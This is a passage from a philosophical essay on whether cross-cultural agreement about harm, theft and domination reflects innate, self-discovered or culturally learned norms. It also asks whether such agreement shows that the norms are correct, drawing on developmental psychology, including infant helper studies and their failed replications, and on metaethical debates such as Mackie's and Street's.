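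But slavery and caste are evidence against any broader prohibition on domination, and better surveys won't remove that evidence. Societies that disagree about theft mostly disagree about who owns what, and those that permit violence usually require that the victim has committed an offence or is an enemy. A society can deny a whole class of people protection from domination for life, even though they have done nothing wrong and belong to no hostile group. Societies therefore agree much less about whom the norm protects, and how much weight it carries, than they do about hitting. They disagree about its weight because many societies with slavery or caste treat obedience as a duty.

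The usual interview would also need changes before it could test domination in children. If the teacher lets one boy decide who uses the swing, she may have made him a monitor, and the others may be obeying her. The story would instead need a boy who threatens to hurt anyone who uses the swing without asking him, and a teacher who says the school has no rule against such threats. A four-year-old who still called his behavior wrong might be objecting to the threatened violence. Asking her about a boy who threatens to tell everyone's secrets would help separate objections to domination from objections to violence.

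## Innate, worked out or taught: explanations of the shared norms

Societies agree most about unprovoked attacks on their own members, less about which takings are theft, and least about domination. According to premise 4, learning from interaction explains whatever agreement there is. Nativists think the shared norms are partly innate, and cultural learning theorists think children learn most of them from their elders. To compare these views with Turiel's, we need to know what happens, according to each, in a child who sees a boy pushed off a swing, and what evidence would show otherwise.

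### From "it hurts" to "people ought not to"

In Turiel's 1983 account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the watching child's reasoning has roughly six steps:

1. She notices that the victim is in pain and why the other boy attacked him.
2. She connects his pain with pain of her own, which she knows to be unpleasant.
3. She considers whether the attacker had a valid motive.
4. She imagines the same scene without the attack.
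5. She judges that this second scene is better, because nobody gets hurt.
6. She infers that people ought not to hit each other.

The main objection is that step 6 does not follow from step 5. Suppose the boy falls off the swing because he lets go of the ropes. He is in just as much pain, and holding on would have been better, but no child concludes that he has wronged anybody. Something other than the comparison must therefore explain why the attack leads her to an "ought".

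We could add the premise that people ought to do whatever has the best results. The inference would then be valid, but a child who believed this would also have to think it wrong to keep her own sweets when someone else is hungrier, and preschoolers mostly don't treat unfair sharing that way. We could instead add that people ought not to hurt others without a good reason. This premise is much more plausible, but it is almost the norm Turiel wanted to explain.

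Step 3 raises a similar problem. To see that wanting a swing is no excuse for hitting, a child must already have some idea of what counts as an excuse. Communities disagree about excuses more than about almost anything else concerning harm. If children worked out what counts as an excuse from seeing pain, it would be hard to explain why a Pashtun man learns that he should kill over an insult and a !Kung man learns that fighting is worthless.

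Turiel could reply that the child isn't making a deduction. Victims protest as well as cry, and their protests treat the attack as something the attacker had no right to do. A child who has often been pushed has made this protest herself, and could come to make it when others are pushed. This is probably the best way to repair the account, and it keeps the learning within children's ordinary interactions. But it doesn't explain why she thinks she is entitled to protest, when a puppy that loses its place at the bowl presumably has no such thought.

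The best evidence for Turiel's view is the experiment in which an adult forbade two unfamiliar actions and preschoolers treated only the one that hurt a puppet as a moral violation. It would count against his view if children who clearly understood that an act hurt someone still saw nothing wrong with it until an adult disapproved. The Munich study of toddlers, in which early judgments about wrongly sorted objects predicted later judgments about harm, already fits his view poorly.

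### A grammar of morality

Nativists borrowed their main argument, known as the poverty of the stimulus, from linguistics. Noam Chomsky argued that the sentences a small child hears fit many different grammars, and that adults rarely correct her grammar, yet she ends up with much the same grammar as everyone around her. He concluded that she must start out with some knowledge of what human grammars are like. The philosopher Susan Dwyer applied the argument to morality in 1999. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held that an innate "Universal Moral Grammar" best explains why children everywhere distinguish morality from convention so early.

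The legal scholar John Mikhail developed the idea in most detail, in a 2007 article and in his book *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011). He began with trolley problems. Most people think a bystander may divert a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. Most also think the bystander may not push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this would also save five people. People give these answers quickly and often can't justify the difference.

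Mikhail explains these judgments by unconscious steps, like those a listener uses to work out the structure of a sentence. The mind first works out who caused what, then separates the agent's goal from his means and from side effects, and applies rules, including one against intentional battery. Pushing the man off the footbridge is battery used as a means of stopping the trolley, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect of diverting it.

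A child with such a grammar recognizes that, to get the swing, the boy deliberately hit someone who hadn't agreed to be hit, and she judges the act wrong by the rule against battery. She doesn't need to compare two versions of the scene. The theory doesn't have to explain how she gets from "it hurts" to "people ought not to", because it includes the "ought" from the start.

Mikhail argues that nobody teaches children these norms, partly because of how skilfully children judge. Three- and four-year-olds distinguish a deliberate act from an accident with the same result, and slightly older children think an accomplice deserves less punishment than the main offender. Few parents explain these distinctions. He also points out that prohibitions of murder and rape appear to be universal or nearly so, and that languages generally have words for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden.

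But the comparison with language is weakest where the argument most relies on it, in how much teaching children receive. Adults correct a toddler's behaviour many times a day but seldom correct her grammar, and the mothers Dahl filmed often mentioned the victim's injury when they stopped a child from hurting someone. The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued in 2010 that no persuasive version of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument applies to morality.

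Railton (2016), in *Moral Learning*, raises a different difficulty for the idea of an innate language module. Before the module could help an infant, she would have to pick out speech from other noise, divide it into repeatable units, and recognize what adults are trying to communicate. She learns all this from data as limited, and with as little instruction, as she has for learning grammar. If general learning can do that much, we have less reason to think it couldn't do the rest. The same difficulty applies to a moral grammar, because an infant can't use one until she can tell that one person meant to hit another.

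Some versions of the theory also fit almost any evidence. Linguists explain the differences between languages by innate principles whose settings vary. Heyes (2019), in *Is morality a gadget?*, quotes Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, who suggest that children may learn how much weight to give different groups of people in a similar way. An innate rule might then say "do not attack members of ___", and each society would fill in the blank. This would explain why the Turkana protect each other's cattle but not the Pokot's. However, if a society could fill in the blank in any way, the rule would explain why societies agree in having a norm, but not any agreement about whom it protects.

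Deaf children in Nicaraguan schools developed a new sign language from the late 1970s, and it became richer than anything the adults around them had offered. Better evidence for moral nativism would be a similar case in which a group of children consistently forbade unprovoked harm although the adults around them did not.

### Helpers and hinderers

Infants could provide more direct evidence, since they have had less time to learn. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a round wooden climber with eyes that tried and failed to get up a hill. Sometimes a helper pushed it to the top, and sometimes a hinderer pushed it down. When offered both characters, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper rather than the hinderer.

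The researchers concluded that the capacity to evaluate others is "universal and unlearned" (quoted in HealthDay's *Babies Identify and Prefer Helpful People*). They also argued that the infants' choices had a crucial component of moral judgment. Their reason, Goldman reports in *origins of morality puppet show style*, was that an infant watching two strangers is an unaffected third party with nothing to gain. Hamlin went further, claiming evidence for "an innate moral core" in the subtitle of *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers* (2013).

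Five years after the first experiment, Damian Scarf and his colleagues noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after the helper had pushed it there, so infants might have preferred the helper only because they associated it with the bouncing. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* reports that changing when the climber bounced easily shifted infants' preferences. In reply, Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, compared the effect of the bouncing with that of a social cue, the direction of the climber's gaze. She concluded that infants preferred the helper when the climber looked towards its goal, which would show them what it was trying to do.

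Other laboratories had trouble repeating the original result. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) reports that only 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper, even though the researchers had detailed advice from Hamlin. Heyes cites a count in which the preference appeared in just 37% of experiments by researchers outside the original group.

Hamlin then helped lead a much larger test, which Kelsey Lucca and colleagues published as *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants, and the analysis included 567 of them, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. The infants watched standardized videos of the hill scene. In the social condition, 49.3% chose the helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed a lifeless object up or down, 55.9%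 chose the character that had pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

Michael Frank, who took part, considers two explanations in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024). The original finding and its successful replications may have been false positives or the result of a confound, or the videos may have been unsuitable, for example because they moved too fast. All the laboratories used the same videos, so the project tested a very large number of infants with only one set of stimuli. Frank admits that the second explanation isn't very comforting, because many experts in the field designed the videos together.

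Hamlin still thinks the preference is real. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, acknowledge the failures, including the large one, but say a meta-analysis that counts them still finds a robust overall preference for helpful characters. They also point to experiments in which infants preferred characters that protected others to those that caused harm. In their own study, run over video calls, one puppet dropped a ball and others either returned it or took it away. Eleven-month-olds looked more at a puppet that had always helped than at one that had always hindered.

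A meta-analysis can't fully make up for failed experiments that nobody published, so the multi-laboratory result deserves more weight for the hill show. With the ball, the evidence of a preference became mixed when a puppet acted out of character one time in five, and it disappeared if the odd act came first. Real siblings are far less consistent than that, so an infant who can judge only people who are always kind or always unkind would learn little from her family this way.

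Even younger infants may show something similar. The notes to *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (2026), an episode of the podcast It's Innate, describe a recent paper in which five-day-olds preferred events where one character helped another to events where one hindered another. If other laboratories confirm this result, it will be hard to explain by learning, since five-day-olds have seen hardly any helping. Heyes rightly objects that psychologists often treat early development as proof of innateness even though infants learn extremely fast, but her objection is much weaker for infants in their first week of life.

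Even a reliable preference for helpers would not amount to a norm. The hinderer on the hill hurts nobody, and an infant may like the helpful character because it would make a useful companion, without thinking the hinderer acted wrongly. Infants also regularly hit family members without provocation, so any innate moral core they have evidently doesn't include a strong objection to hitting people themselves.

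### Learning from adults who aren't teaching

In *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007), the philosopher Jesse Prinz defends the view that children acquire norms from their elders, and he gives feelings a larger role in this than lectures. Parents punish a child who hits, withdraw their affection, or make her look at the crying victim. She comes to feel bad at the thought of hitting and angry when others do it, and on Prinz's view her moral conviction consists of these feelings. He explains widespread prohibitions by pointing out that a society could hardly survive if its members freely attacked one another.

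Prinz also argues that small children distinguish hitting from wearing pyjamas to school because adults react differently to the two. Dahl's observations of American mothers fit this explanation, but a child who learned only from the severity of the reaction would confuse harm with whatever else her parents were strict about.

Heyes distinguishes learning about people from learning from them. A child learns about people when she learns to recognize faces by looking at people's faces, and it makes no difference how well those people recognize faces themselves. A child in West Africa learns from adults how to remove the cyanide from bitter manioc, and what she learns depends on what they know. Trying to work it out alone would probably kill her. Heyes uses "culture" only for information that people pass on in this second way.

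When the child at the swing notices that a boy who gets pushed cries, she learns something about other people, and she would learn it even if everyone around her were indifferent. If a teacher winces and the child senses that something is badly wrong, she is learning from the teacher, who winces only because she already holds a norm. Heyes describes norms as leaking out of adults through emotional reactions that they don't intend as lessons.

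This is a serious problem for constructivists. Turiel says the child can reach her conclusion without being told, and he may be right, but the absence of instruction doesn't mean she worked it out alone. To show that she did, researchers would also have to rule out cues such as winces, frowns and sharp breaths. Premise 4 has the same ambiguity, because both kinds of learning happen during interaction. Of the two, only learning about people would lead children everywhere to the core prohibitions regardless of what their elders think.

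Sterelny, whose view is close to Heyes's, emphasizes how children's surroundings are arranged for them. Adults tell stories full of villains, settle quarrels in front of younger children, and choose when to leave playmates to sort things out. He accepts that people reliably develop norms and that natural selection probably favoured the ability to do so. But he thinks a well-organized environment and general emotional responses can explain this without innate rules.

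Children sometimes seem to hold firm convictions that their elders lack, which is some evidence that they don't simply absorb their elders' norms. Maltreated children, like other children, distinguish harm from broken convention, though they may have learned the norm from teachers or classmates. In Ross's study of toys, young siblings gave priority to owners although their parents didn't consistently do so. The parents could still have conveyed the idea in other ways, for instance by asking "whose is this?" before deciding who got the toy.

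Heyes set out to discover whether morality is a "gadget", a set of abilities that people build from culturally inherited information, and reports that so far she has failed. One reason she gives is that laboratory experiments and computer models can show how children could learn morality, but showing how they do learn it would require more observation of their everyday lives.

### Rules backed by feeling

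The philosopher Shaun Nichols explains these norms through both teaching and emotion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his account, children learn from other people which acts are forbidden, such as hitting and bad table manners. They also have strong feelings about some of these acts, especially those that make someone suffer. Rules backed by such feelings seem to hold whatever the authorities say, while other rules seem to depend on authority. Teaching thus explains the "ought", which Turiel's account did not.

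Nichols predicted the same for disgust. He told people about Bill, who spits in his water at a dinner party before drinking it, and asked whether this would be all right if the hosts had said beforehand that anyone could spit in their food or drink. People tended to say it would still be wrong, as they do about hitting but not about wearing pyjamas. Those who were less easily disgusted were more willing to let the hosts decide.

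Royzman, Leeman and Baron repeated the experiment in 2009 and asked whether Bill's behaviour had affected anyone badly. Most participants (71%) thought it had affected the other guests, and these people were more likely to condemn him even if the hosts allowed it. When the researchers measured disgust two weeks before telling the stories, disgust no longer predicted who would think the act wrong regardless of local norms, and only the belief that the act was harmful did. This removes much of the support for Nichols's general claim about feelings. His explanation of hitting might still be right, because people who believe that an act hurts someone usually feel something about it too.

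Offenders with psychopathic traits offer another test, since they tend to feel little when others suffer. James Blair found in 1995 that such men treated both moral and conventional transgressions as wrong regardless of authority, instead of separating the two in the usual way. Nichols's theory doesn't predict this. In 2012, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl tested 109 prison inmates and found that overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well inmates told the two kinds apart. Adults may have learned the right answers long ago without having the feelings, so children would make a better test.

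Royzman and his colleagues proposed their own nativist account, in which people have an innate "proto-prohibition" against harming others. Children still learn from others which acts are wrong, but the proto-prohibition makes the rules they learn about harm seem to hold whatever anyone in charge says. This account fits the interviews well but would be difficult to tell apart from Nichols's, in which children also learn the rules from others and something in them makes the rules feel unconditional.

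The tendency to catch other people's distress may be partly learned, though many psychologists assume it is inherited. Heyes cites findings that newborns cry more at a recording of their own crying than at another newborn's, and less at a six-month-old's. An innate response to other people's distress should not be stronger for the infant's own cry. She suggests that infants hear themselves cry whenever they are upset and so learn to connect the sound with the feeling. In an experiment, adults smiled while watching someone grimace, and 16 repetitions were enough to make them smile at grimaces.

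If she is right, nearly all hearing infants will come to find crying unpleasant because they hear themselves cry. The response would then be close to universal without being innate or learned from others. This would be the kind of explanation premise 4 needs, but it would explain only why a victim's crying bothers a child, not why the child thinks the attacker did wrong.

### How a few examples could teach a rule

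Nichols has more recently argued that ordinary statistical inference can explain the fine detail of moral rules (in a 2016 article with several colleagues, and then in *Rational Rules*, 2021). He answers Mikhail's argument by showing how a child could learn a precise rule from very little evidence.

Suppose a child has heard adults object to hitting, pushing and biting. The rule might be that people must not hurt others. It might also be the broader rule that they must not let others get hurt, which would require her to step in when someone else is in danger. Every objection she has heard fits both. Say that a small child could break the narrow rule in 10 ways, and the broad rule in those 10 ways and 20 more. If adults object to violations at random, the chance of hearing those three particular objections is:

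- under the narrow rule, (1/10)³, or 1 in 1,000;
- under the broad rule, (1/30)³, or 1 in 27,000.

The evidence therefore favours the narrow rule by 27 to 1 after only three examples. If the broad rule were correct, it would be a strange coincidence that nobody had objected to a failure to help. The child only needs to be sensitive to such coincidences, without doing sums, as children seem to be when they learn what words refer to.

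Children can also infer whom a rule protects in the same way. A Turkana boy who hears people condemn the theft of Turkana cattle, but never the theft of Pokot cattle, has good evidence that the rule covers only Turkana. Children who learn this way will pick up the limits of their community's norms as accurately as the norms themselves. If children everywhere learn this way, their norms will be about as similar as the examples they hear.

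Statistical learning might explain authority independence too. Ayars and Nichols reported in 2020 that people treat wide agreement about a claim as evidence that it is true for everyone, not just for some groups. A child who knows that other schools have other uniforms, but has never heard anyone defend unprovoked hitting, could reasonably conclude that such hitting is wrong everywhere.

This account has to assume that the child already looks for rules and can think of the right candidates. It also assumes that adults object to a representative sample of violations. But adults may notice a blow more easily than a failure to help, and a child who didn't allow for this would infer too narrow a rule. Most of the experiments tested adults, who have had decades to learn what rules are like.

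### Partners who owe each other something

Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who has compared children with chimpanzees, traces obligation to cooperation. In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), he argues that early humans had to work together to get food and needed to be good partners. Two people who agree to do something together form a joint commitment. Each may hold the other to it, and each accepts that the other's complaint about a breach is fair. In his account, as groups grew, people extended this attitude from their partner to everyone in their group.

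Children seem to understand such commitments by the age of three. In a 2009 study by Tomasello and three colleagues, an adult either agreed with a child to play a game together or just joined in. When the adult stopped playing, three-year-olds who had made an agreement were more likely to try to bring her back. When something more attractive tempted them away, they were also more likely to let her know they were leaving, for example by saying something, rather than just walk off. Two-year-olds didn't distinguish between the two situations.

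Joint commitment offers an explanation of why a child thinks she is entitled to protest when a partner breaks an agreement, since the partner has wronged her and not merely disappointed her. But the boy on the swing has made no agreement with his attacker. Joint commitment explains fair shares and promises better than the wrongness of hitting a stranger, which children seem to recognize earlier and more firmly than unfairness. It does fit the evidence about whom the norms protect, including the Rendille's regard for their Samburu allies, because a norm that began among partners should protect partners and fellow group members best.

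### A map of what is good and bad for others

Railton accepts that children learn a great deal from others but thinks they can also go beyond what their community believes. In his account, they learn about morality through the same general processes they use to learn about the physical world. They predict what will happen and correct themselves when they are wrong, and they need no special moral faculty to do so.

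Railton starts with rats in mazes. A rat that explores a maze builds a map of it that doesn't depend on where the rat is standing. While the rat rests, the cells that encode the map become active in sequences that include routes in directions it never travelled and shortcuts it never took. Railton thinks infants build comparable maps of their social surroundings, which represent how good or bad an action is for the people it affects, not just for the infant. Empathy helps them do this by letting them simulate what someone else is going through.

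This makes step 5 of Turiel's account much easier to understand. The child judges that it is better if the boy doesn't get hurt because her map assigns a bad value to his pain, just as it assigns a good value to a meal someone else is enjoying. Railton also lists features he thinks mark a moral point of view, including impartiality, consistency, concern for harm and benefit, and independence from special authority. A four-year-old who says that hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it shows at least the last of these.

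However, it is still hard to explain how a child moves from judging an act better to judging it obligatory. Knowing what hurts people is just as useful to a bully choosing which threats to make. Railton requires moral thinking to guide action, but this knowledge alone doesn't ensure that a child will care enough about the boy's pain to object, or that she will think of her objection as more than a preference.

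Railton's view, unlike pure cultural learning, predicts that people will sometimes notice that a practice does harm and turn against it even though their community approves. The Druze women who considered their husbands' control unfair are an example, as are the Greeks whose objections to slavery Aristotle tried to answer. But neither group invented its objection in isolation, and both may have extended a local norm, such as fairness between equals, to people it had previously left out.

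### Why agreement can't settle it

All three accounts predict that societies will agree that unprovoked hitting is wrong. If the prohibition is innate, children everywhere will have it. If children work it out from experience, they will reach the same conclusion everywhere because blows hurt and victims cry in every society. If they learn it from their elders, every surviving culture will teach some version of it, because groups whose members attacked each other at will would have broken up.

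If agreement is 90% likely under each account, someone who thought the accounts equally plausible should still think so after learning that every society forbids unprovoked hitting. Evidence helps decide between theories only if it is more likely under one than another. More surveys that find the same agreement will therefore add little support for premise 4, even if they are useful for premise 3.

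The differences between societies are more informative than the similarities. The first-possession rule appears late among Kikuyu children, which counts against its being innate. Foragers' norms about meat are what we would expect if cultures develop norms to solve the problems they face. Experiments by House and colleagues suggest that a readiness to learn local norms is more widespread than any particular norm of sharing.

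The balance therefore probably differs between the three prohibitions. Every child can see a victim's pain, and it clearly affects what children think of an act, so learning about people can plausibly explain much of the agreement on unprovoked harm. Children mostly depend on others to learn who owns a field or a share of meat. Societies agree so little about domination that a theory of universal learning has little to explain there. People who live under a bully can discover for themselves that they hate it, but they have often failed to conclude that nobody should be treated that way.

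### Observations that would separate the accounts

Researchers have made some of the observations that could decide between these explanations, but usually only in part.

| Observation | What it could show | What researchers have done |
|---|---|---|
| Compare children from communities where adults scold toddlers for hitting with children from communities where they don't | If both condemn hitting equally early and firmly, adults' disapproval isn't necessary | Ethnographers have described lenient families, but apparently nobody has measured both the adults' reactions and the children's later judgments |
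| Vary a victim's pain and an adult's reaction separately, using unfamiliar acts | Which of them makes children treat an act as a moral violation | One experiment varied the pain and kept the prohibition constant |
| Test infants in their first days | Whether they prefer helping before they can have learned much about it | One study reports such a preference in five-day-olds |
| Give people examples of violations and ask what the rule is | Whether ordinary inference can produce detailed rules | Nichols and his colleagues have done this, mostly with adults |
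| Test people who feel little at others' distress | Whether the prohibition needs an emotion behind it | Studies of adult offenders disagree |

The missing half of the puppet experiment would be fairly easy to run. An adult could react cheerfully when an unfamiliar act hurts a puppet and sternly when another only makes a box beep. If preschoolers still objected more to the act that hurt, neither the adult's words nor any unintended disapproval during the experiment could be the reason. What the children had learned at home still could be, so researchers would want to test the youngest children who can understand the questions.

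Comparing communities is harder, because families that react differently to hitting also differ in other ways. The low-income American mothers who urged their toddlers to hit back come closest to a natural experiment, but they didn't approve of hitting first. A better comparison would need toddlers whose playmates cry when hit, but whose adults ignore unprovoked hitting or laugh at it. Researchers could then ask these children at age four whether hitting is wrong even when the teacher allows it. If they said yes as firmly as children whose parents had scolded them, cultural learning theorists would have to find some other adult they could have learned it from. If they saw nothing wrong with hitting until much later, premise 4 would be doubtful even for harm, because they would have seen their playmates cry just as other children do.

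## Whether agreement shows that the norms are correct

Even if almost everyone condemns unprovoked hitting, that agreement alone does not show that unprovoked hitting is wrong. For much of history, people in many societies also accepted the enslavement of outsiders. So either agreement is no evidence that a norm is correct, or it is evidence only under conditions that the acceptance of slavery did not meet.

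### Moral judgments and correct judgments

The philosopher William Frankena pointed out that "moral" can mean the opposite of "non-moral" or the opposite of "immoral." In the first sense, a moral judgment differs in kind from a judgment about law or taste. In the second, calling a judgment moral is closer to calling it right. Turiel's interview tests only whether a judgment is moral in the first sense. The Brahmans in Bhubaneswar gave the moral pattern of answers about a son who eats chicken the day after his father dies. Someone can accept that they were making a moral judgment and still think they were mistaken about the chicken.

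According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turiel's followers and some of their critics sometimes seem to mistake evidence that a judgment is moral rather than conventional for proof that it is true. The entry cites a passage in a 2001 book by Nucci as an example.

Children's confidence that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says doesn't settle whether the norm is correct either. It may seem to support moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. But Levy and Weinshtock Saadon, in *Evolutionary debunking of (arguments for) moral realism*, argue that if natural selection explains why morality seems objective to us, that impression gives realism much less support.

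### The argument from convergence

A better argument for realism starts from agreement between people who had no chance to copy one another. Applied to the core prohibitions, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People in different societies agree that unprovoked harm and theft are wrong.
2. They reached this view independently.
3. The best explanation of their agreement is that they are all responding to something real.
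4. The norms are therefore probably correct.

According to *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, the philosopher Michael Smith observed that moral debate has tended to bring people's views together, and inferred that rational, fully informed people would probably settle their remaining disagreements too. He thought the best explanation for this convergence was that there are moral facts that people can come to know.

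The first premise is true only of fairly narrow norms against unprovoked attacks on members of one's own society and against taking what clearly belongs to a neighbour. Societies agree so little about domination that the argument barely applies to it.

A calculation shows why the second premise matters. Suppose five witnesses answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If all five independently say yes, the probability that they are right is about 88% (odds of 1.5⁵ to 1). If four of them merely repeated the first, the probability is still 60%. And if each witness is right only half the time, it stays at 50% however many of them agree. Agreement can therefore add to the evidence only if the witnesses are independent and each is right more than half the time.

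Agreement between societies is stronger evidence that the norms are correct if people accepted them independently, and whether they did depends on why the societies agree. If children learn the norms from their elders, the agreement of a million people in one society may count as only one independent judgment. Different societies could still count separately, but perhaps only those that restrained violence among their members have survived. The surviving societies would then be a biased sample, because those without such restraints would be missing. If the norms are innate, people everywhere inherited them from the same ancestors, so their agreement isn't independent either.

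Turiel's account helps the argument most, because in it each child works out the norm for herself. But all the children have similar bodies and emotions, which could lead them to the same mistake, just as thermometers with the same fault show the same wrong temperature. Shared faculties can also be reliable. People have similar eyes, and their agreement that there is a tree in the garden is excellent evidence that there is one. However, we know how eyes detect trees, and we can check by walking up to the tree. A defender of the third premise needs to explain how people detect wrongness.

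*Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* raises a similar objection to Smith. Views can converge for reasons unrelated to good reasoning, so a realist needs further evidence that people converged for the right reasons. In 2016, Michael Huemer tried to supply some, arguing that many societies have moved towards liberal values over the centuries and that the best explanation is that people have come to recognize these values as correct. Nathan Cofnas replied that a better explanation is self-interest, together with the greater empathy people develop as their living conditions improve. But empathy could fit either explanation. In the case of slavery, it may just have changed how people felt, or it may have made them notice what slavery did to slaves.

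### Mackie's argument from disagreement

J. L. Mackie, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), argued in the opposite direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* explains that he began with how widely moral views vary and how hard it is to resolve the differences. Mackie thought these differences more likely arise because people come to approve of the way they already live than because some cultures perceive moral facts less well than others, as a realist could say. For instance, he thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. In a passage quoted in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he wrote that the realist has to treat most perceptions of value as "seriously inadequate and badly distorted".

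Mackie's argument from moral disagreement is the convergence argument in reverse, since both look for the best explanation of a pattern in people's opinions. Limited agreement about harm and theft weakens his argument where the agreement holds, because there is no disagreement there to explain. It doesn't refute him, because he could say that every way of life involves people who are easily hurt and need to keep some things for themselves, so everyone approves of rules that protect them.

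Mackie's explanation also fits the disagreements about scope. The Turkana approve of raids on groups they regularly fight, and the Rendille approve of cooperating with a neighbour they need to stay on good terms with. A realist can reply that people often get things wrong when they have something to gain. Slave owners profited from believing that slaves were better off with a master, and we would expect them to believe it even if it were false. Disagreement is better evidence for Mackie when neither side has much at stake, as with the chicken dinner in Bhubaneswar, but there the two sides also disagreed about what happens to the dead.

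Mackie denied that there are objective values. On the usual reading, which Ridge summarizes in *Reinventing Ethics*, Mackie also held that all substantive moral claims are untrue. "Slavery is wrong" would then be no truer than "slavery is permissible". *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* disputes this reading and argues that he was not a moral nihilist.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street uses agreement itself as evidence against realism. She lists judgments that people make in very different cultures: that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that they should repay kindness, and that they have reason to shun or punish someone who harms them deliberately. People could in principle have believed the opposite, but creatures that saw kinship as a reason to harm someone would have attacked their own young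 and left few descendants. In her account, natural selection influenced our moral opinions indirectly, by shaping simpler tendencies to feel that something calls for a certain response.

Street asks realists how this process is related to the moral truth. If the two are unrelated, our moral judgments are probably mostly wrong, and any correct ones are correct by luck. She compares forming judgments this way to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.

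A realist could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognize moral truths. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better, namely that certain judgments spread because of the behaviour they produced, whether or not they were true. Parents who thought they should look after their children did so, and more of those children survived. The simpler hypothesis also explains why people tend to treat outsiders worse, since help given to insiders was more likely to reach relatives or people who would return it. A realist who thinks outsiders deserve equal treatment can't explain this tendency as the perception of a moral truth.

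Street argues that we can only test a moral judgment against other moral judgments. If selection distorted all of them, people who try to correct their inherited biases by thinking carefully must rely on judgments that are also biased.

Her argument undermines the assumption that each society is more likely to be right than wrong about morality. If she is right, agreement among societies that unprovoked harm is wrong is not evidence that it is wrong, no matter how many societies agree or how independently they came to that view.

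Pain may seem to be an exception, because it seems bad whatever anyone thinks about it. Street asks what the realist means by pain. If it is just a sensation, someone could take a drug that made him enjoy it, and it would be odd to insist that he still had a reason to stop it. If pain has to be something the sufferer is inclined to avoid, its badness depends on his attitude. A realist could accept this and say that moral facts need only be independent of our beliefs and judgments, not of our likes and dislikes. Even then, the fact that pain is bad for the person who feels it doesn't establish that other people mustn't cause it.

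Street admits that her evolutionary premises are speculative. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* casts doubt on them, and on similar claims by the philosopher Richard Joyce. According to *Evolutionary hypotheses and moral skepticism*, we don't yet have the evidence to tell whether morality evolved in a way that undermines moral knowledge, and this uncertainty may itself be a reason for scepticism. Street also says that any good causal explanation of our values that leaves out moral truth would create the same dilemma, so her argument doesn't depend on Darwin. An explanation based on cultural learning could create it just as well as one based on natural selection.

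### Moral facts as facts about cooperation

Street thought it unclear how recognizing moral truths could have helped anyone survive. In *Evolution and Moral Realism*, Sterelny and Fraser (2017) answer that moral facts are facts about which practices support stable cooperation that is fair enough for almost everyone to want it to continue. Recognizing such facts would benefit people, since those who deal fairly are more likely to find good partners. On this view, a moral rule is true if it belongs to a set of norms that would work nearly as well for the group as any other. Whether it does so does not depend on what anyone believes.

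Different groups may need different norms, depending on their size and way of life. Sharing meat on demand may suit foragers best, while farmers may do best if people can keep what they grow. Both groups could be right about what counts as theft in their own case, so their disagreement is less damaging to moral realism than Mackie thought.

Sterelny and Fraser claim only that some of our moral thinking is accurate. They compare it to ancient astronomy, which helped sailors navigate even though it was wrong about what stars are and how the planets move. People may likewise pick up norms that make cooperation work without understanding why, for example by noticing how others react to them or by watching how people with different norms fare. Groups with better norms may also do better. But norms also coordinate behaviour and mark group membership, and a bad norm can do both as well as a good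 one.

They give "do not be cruel" as an example of a norm that people accept partly because it is true. They admit that we would probably respond to cruelty differently if cooperation required wide public support for cruel punishment. A critic could say that cruelty would still be wrong even then. Street has another objection to theories of this type. To decide that moral facts are facts about cooperation rather than about something else, we have to use the same evolved judgments whose reliability is in doubt.

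*A Biological Alternative to Moral Explanations* (Millum, 2008) discusses the more general argument that moral facts are natural facts and must be real because the best explanations of some phenomena depend on them. Millum offers a biological account of what morality is for, which could explain those phenomena instead.

### Railton's naturalist realism

Railton, whose account of moral learning starts from rats in mazes, is also a realist who thinks moral facts are natural facts. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), he rejects the idea that we could find out what is right by averaging people's opinions. The average opinion was very different two or three hundred years ago, and we think it has improved in some respects since. He points instead to our practices of moral criticism, which we use to correct opinions.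 He believes most theories share certain features of moral thinking, including giving equal weight to everyone an action affects.

Railton compares these practices with the ways we test beliefs about the world, but he doesn't claim to prove that the practices are reliable. Nobody can prove that we have knowledge without relying on some of it, yet our methods of checking evidence have made science and technology possible. Similarly, we can ask whether moral criticism helps people solve their problems, for instance by finding arrangements that benefit everyone. Street would say that we use our existing values to decide what counts as a solution.

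Railton and Street disagree less than the label "realist" suggests. Railton holds that what is good for a person is roughly what that person would want to want if fully informed. Street classifies this view as antirealist because a change in the person's attitudes could change what is good for him, so her dilemma does not apply to it. The view is also useful for judging slavery, because it makes what is good for a slave depend on what the slave would want, not on what his owner thinks.

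### If every society accepted enslaving outsiders

If every society had independently come to condemn enslaving its own members and approve of enslaving outsiders, the convergence argument would support both parts of the norm. A defender of the argument would probably reply that greed explains the approval and moral insight explains the condemnation. That may be true, but then the cause of the agreement matters more than its extent.

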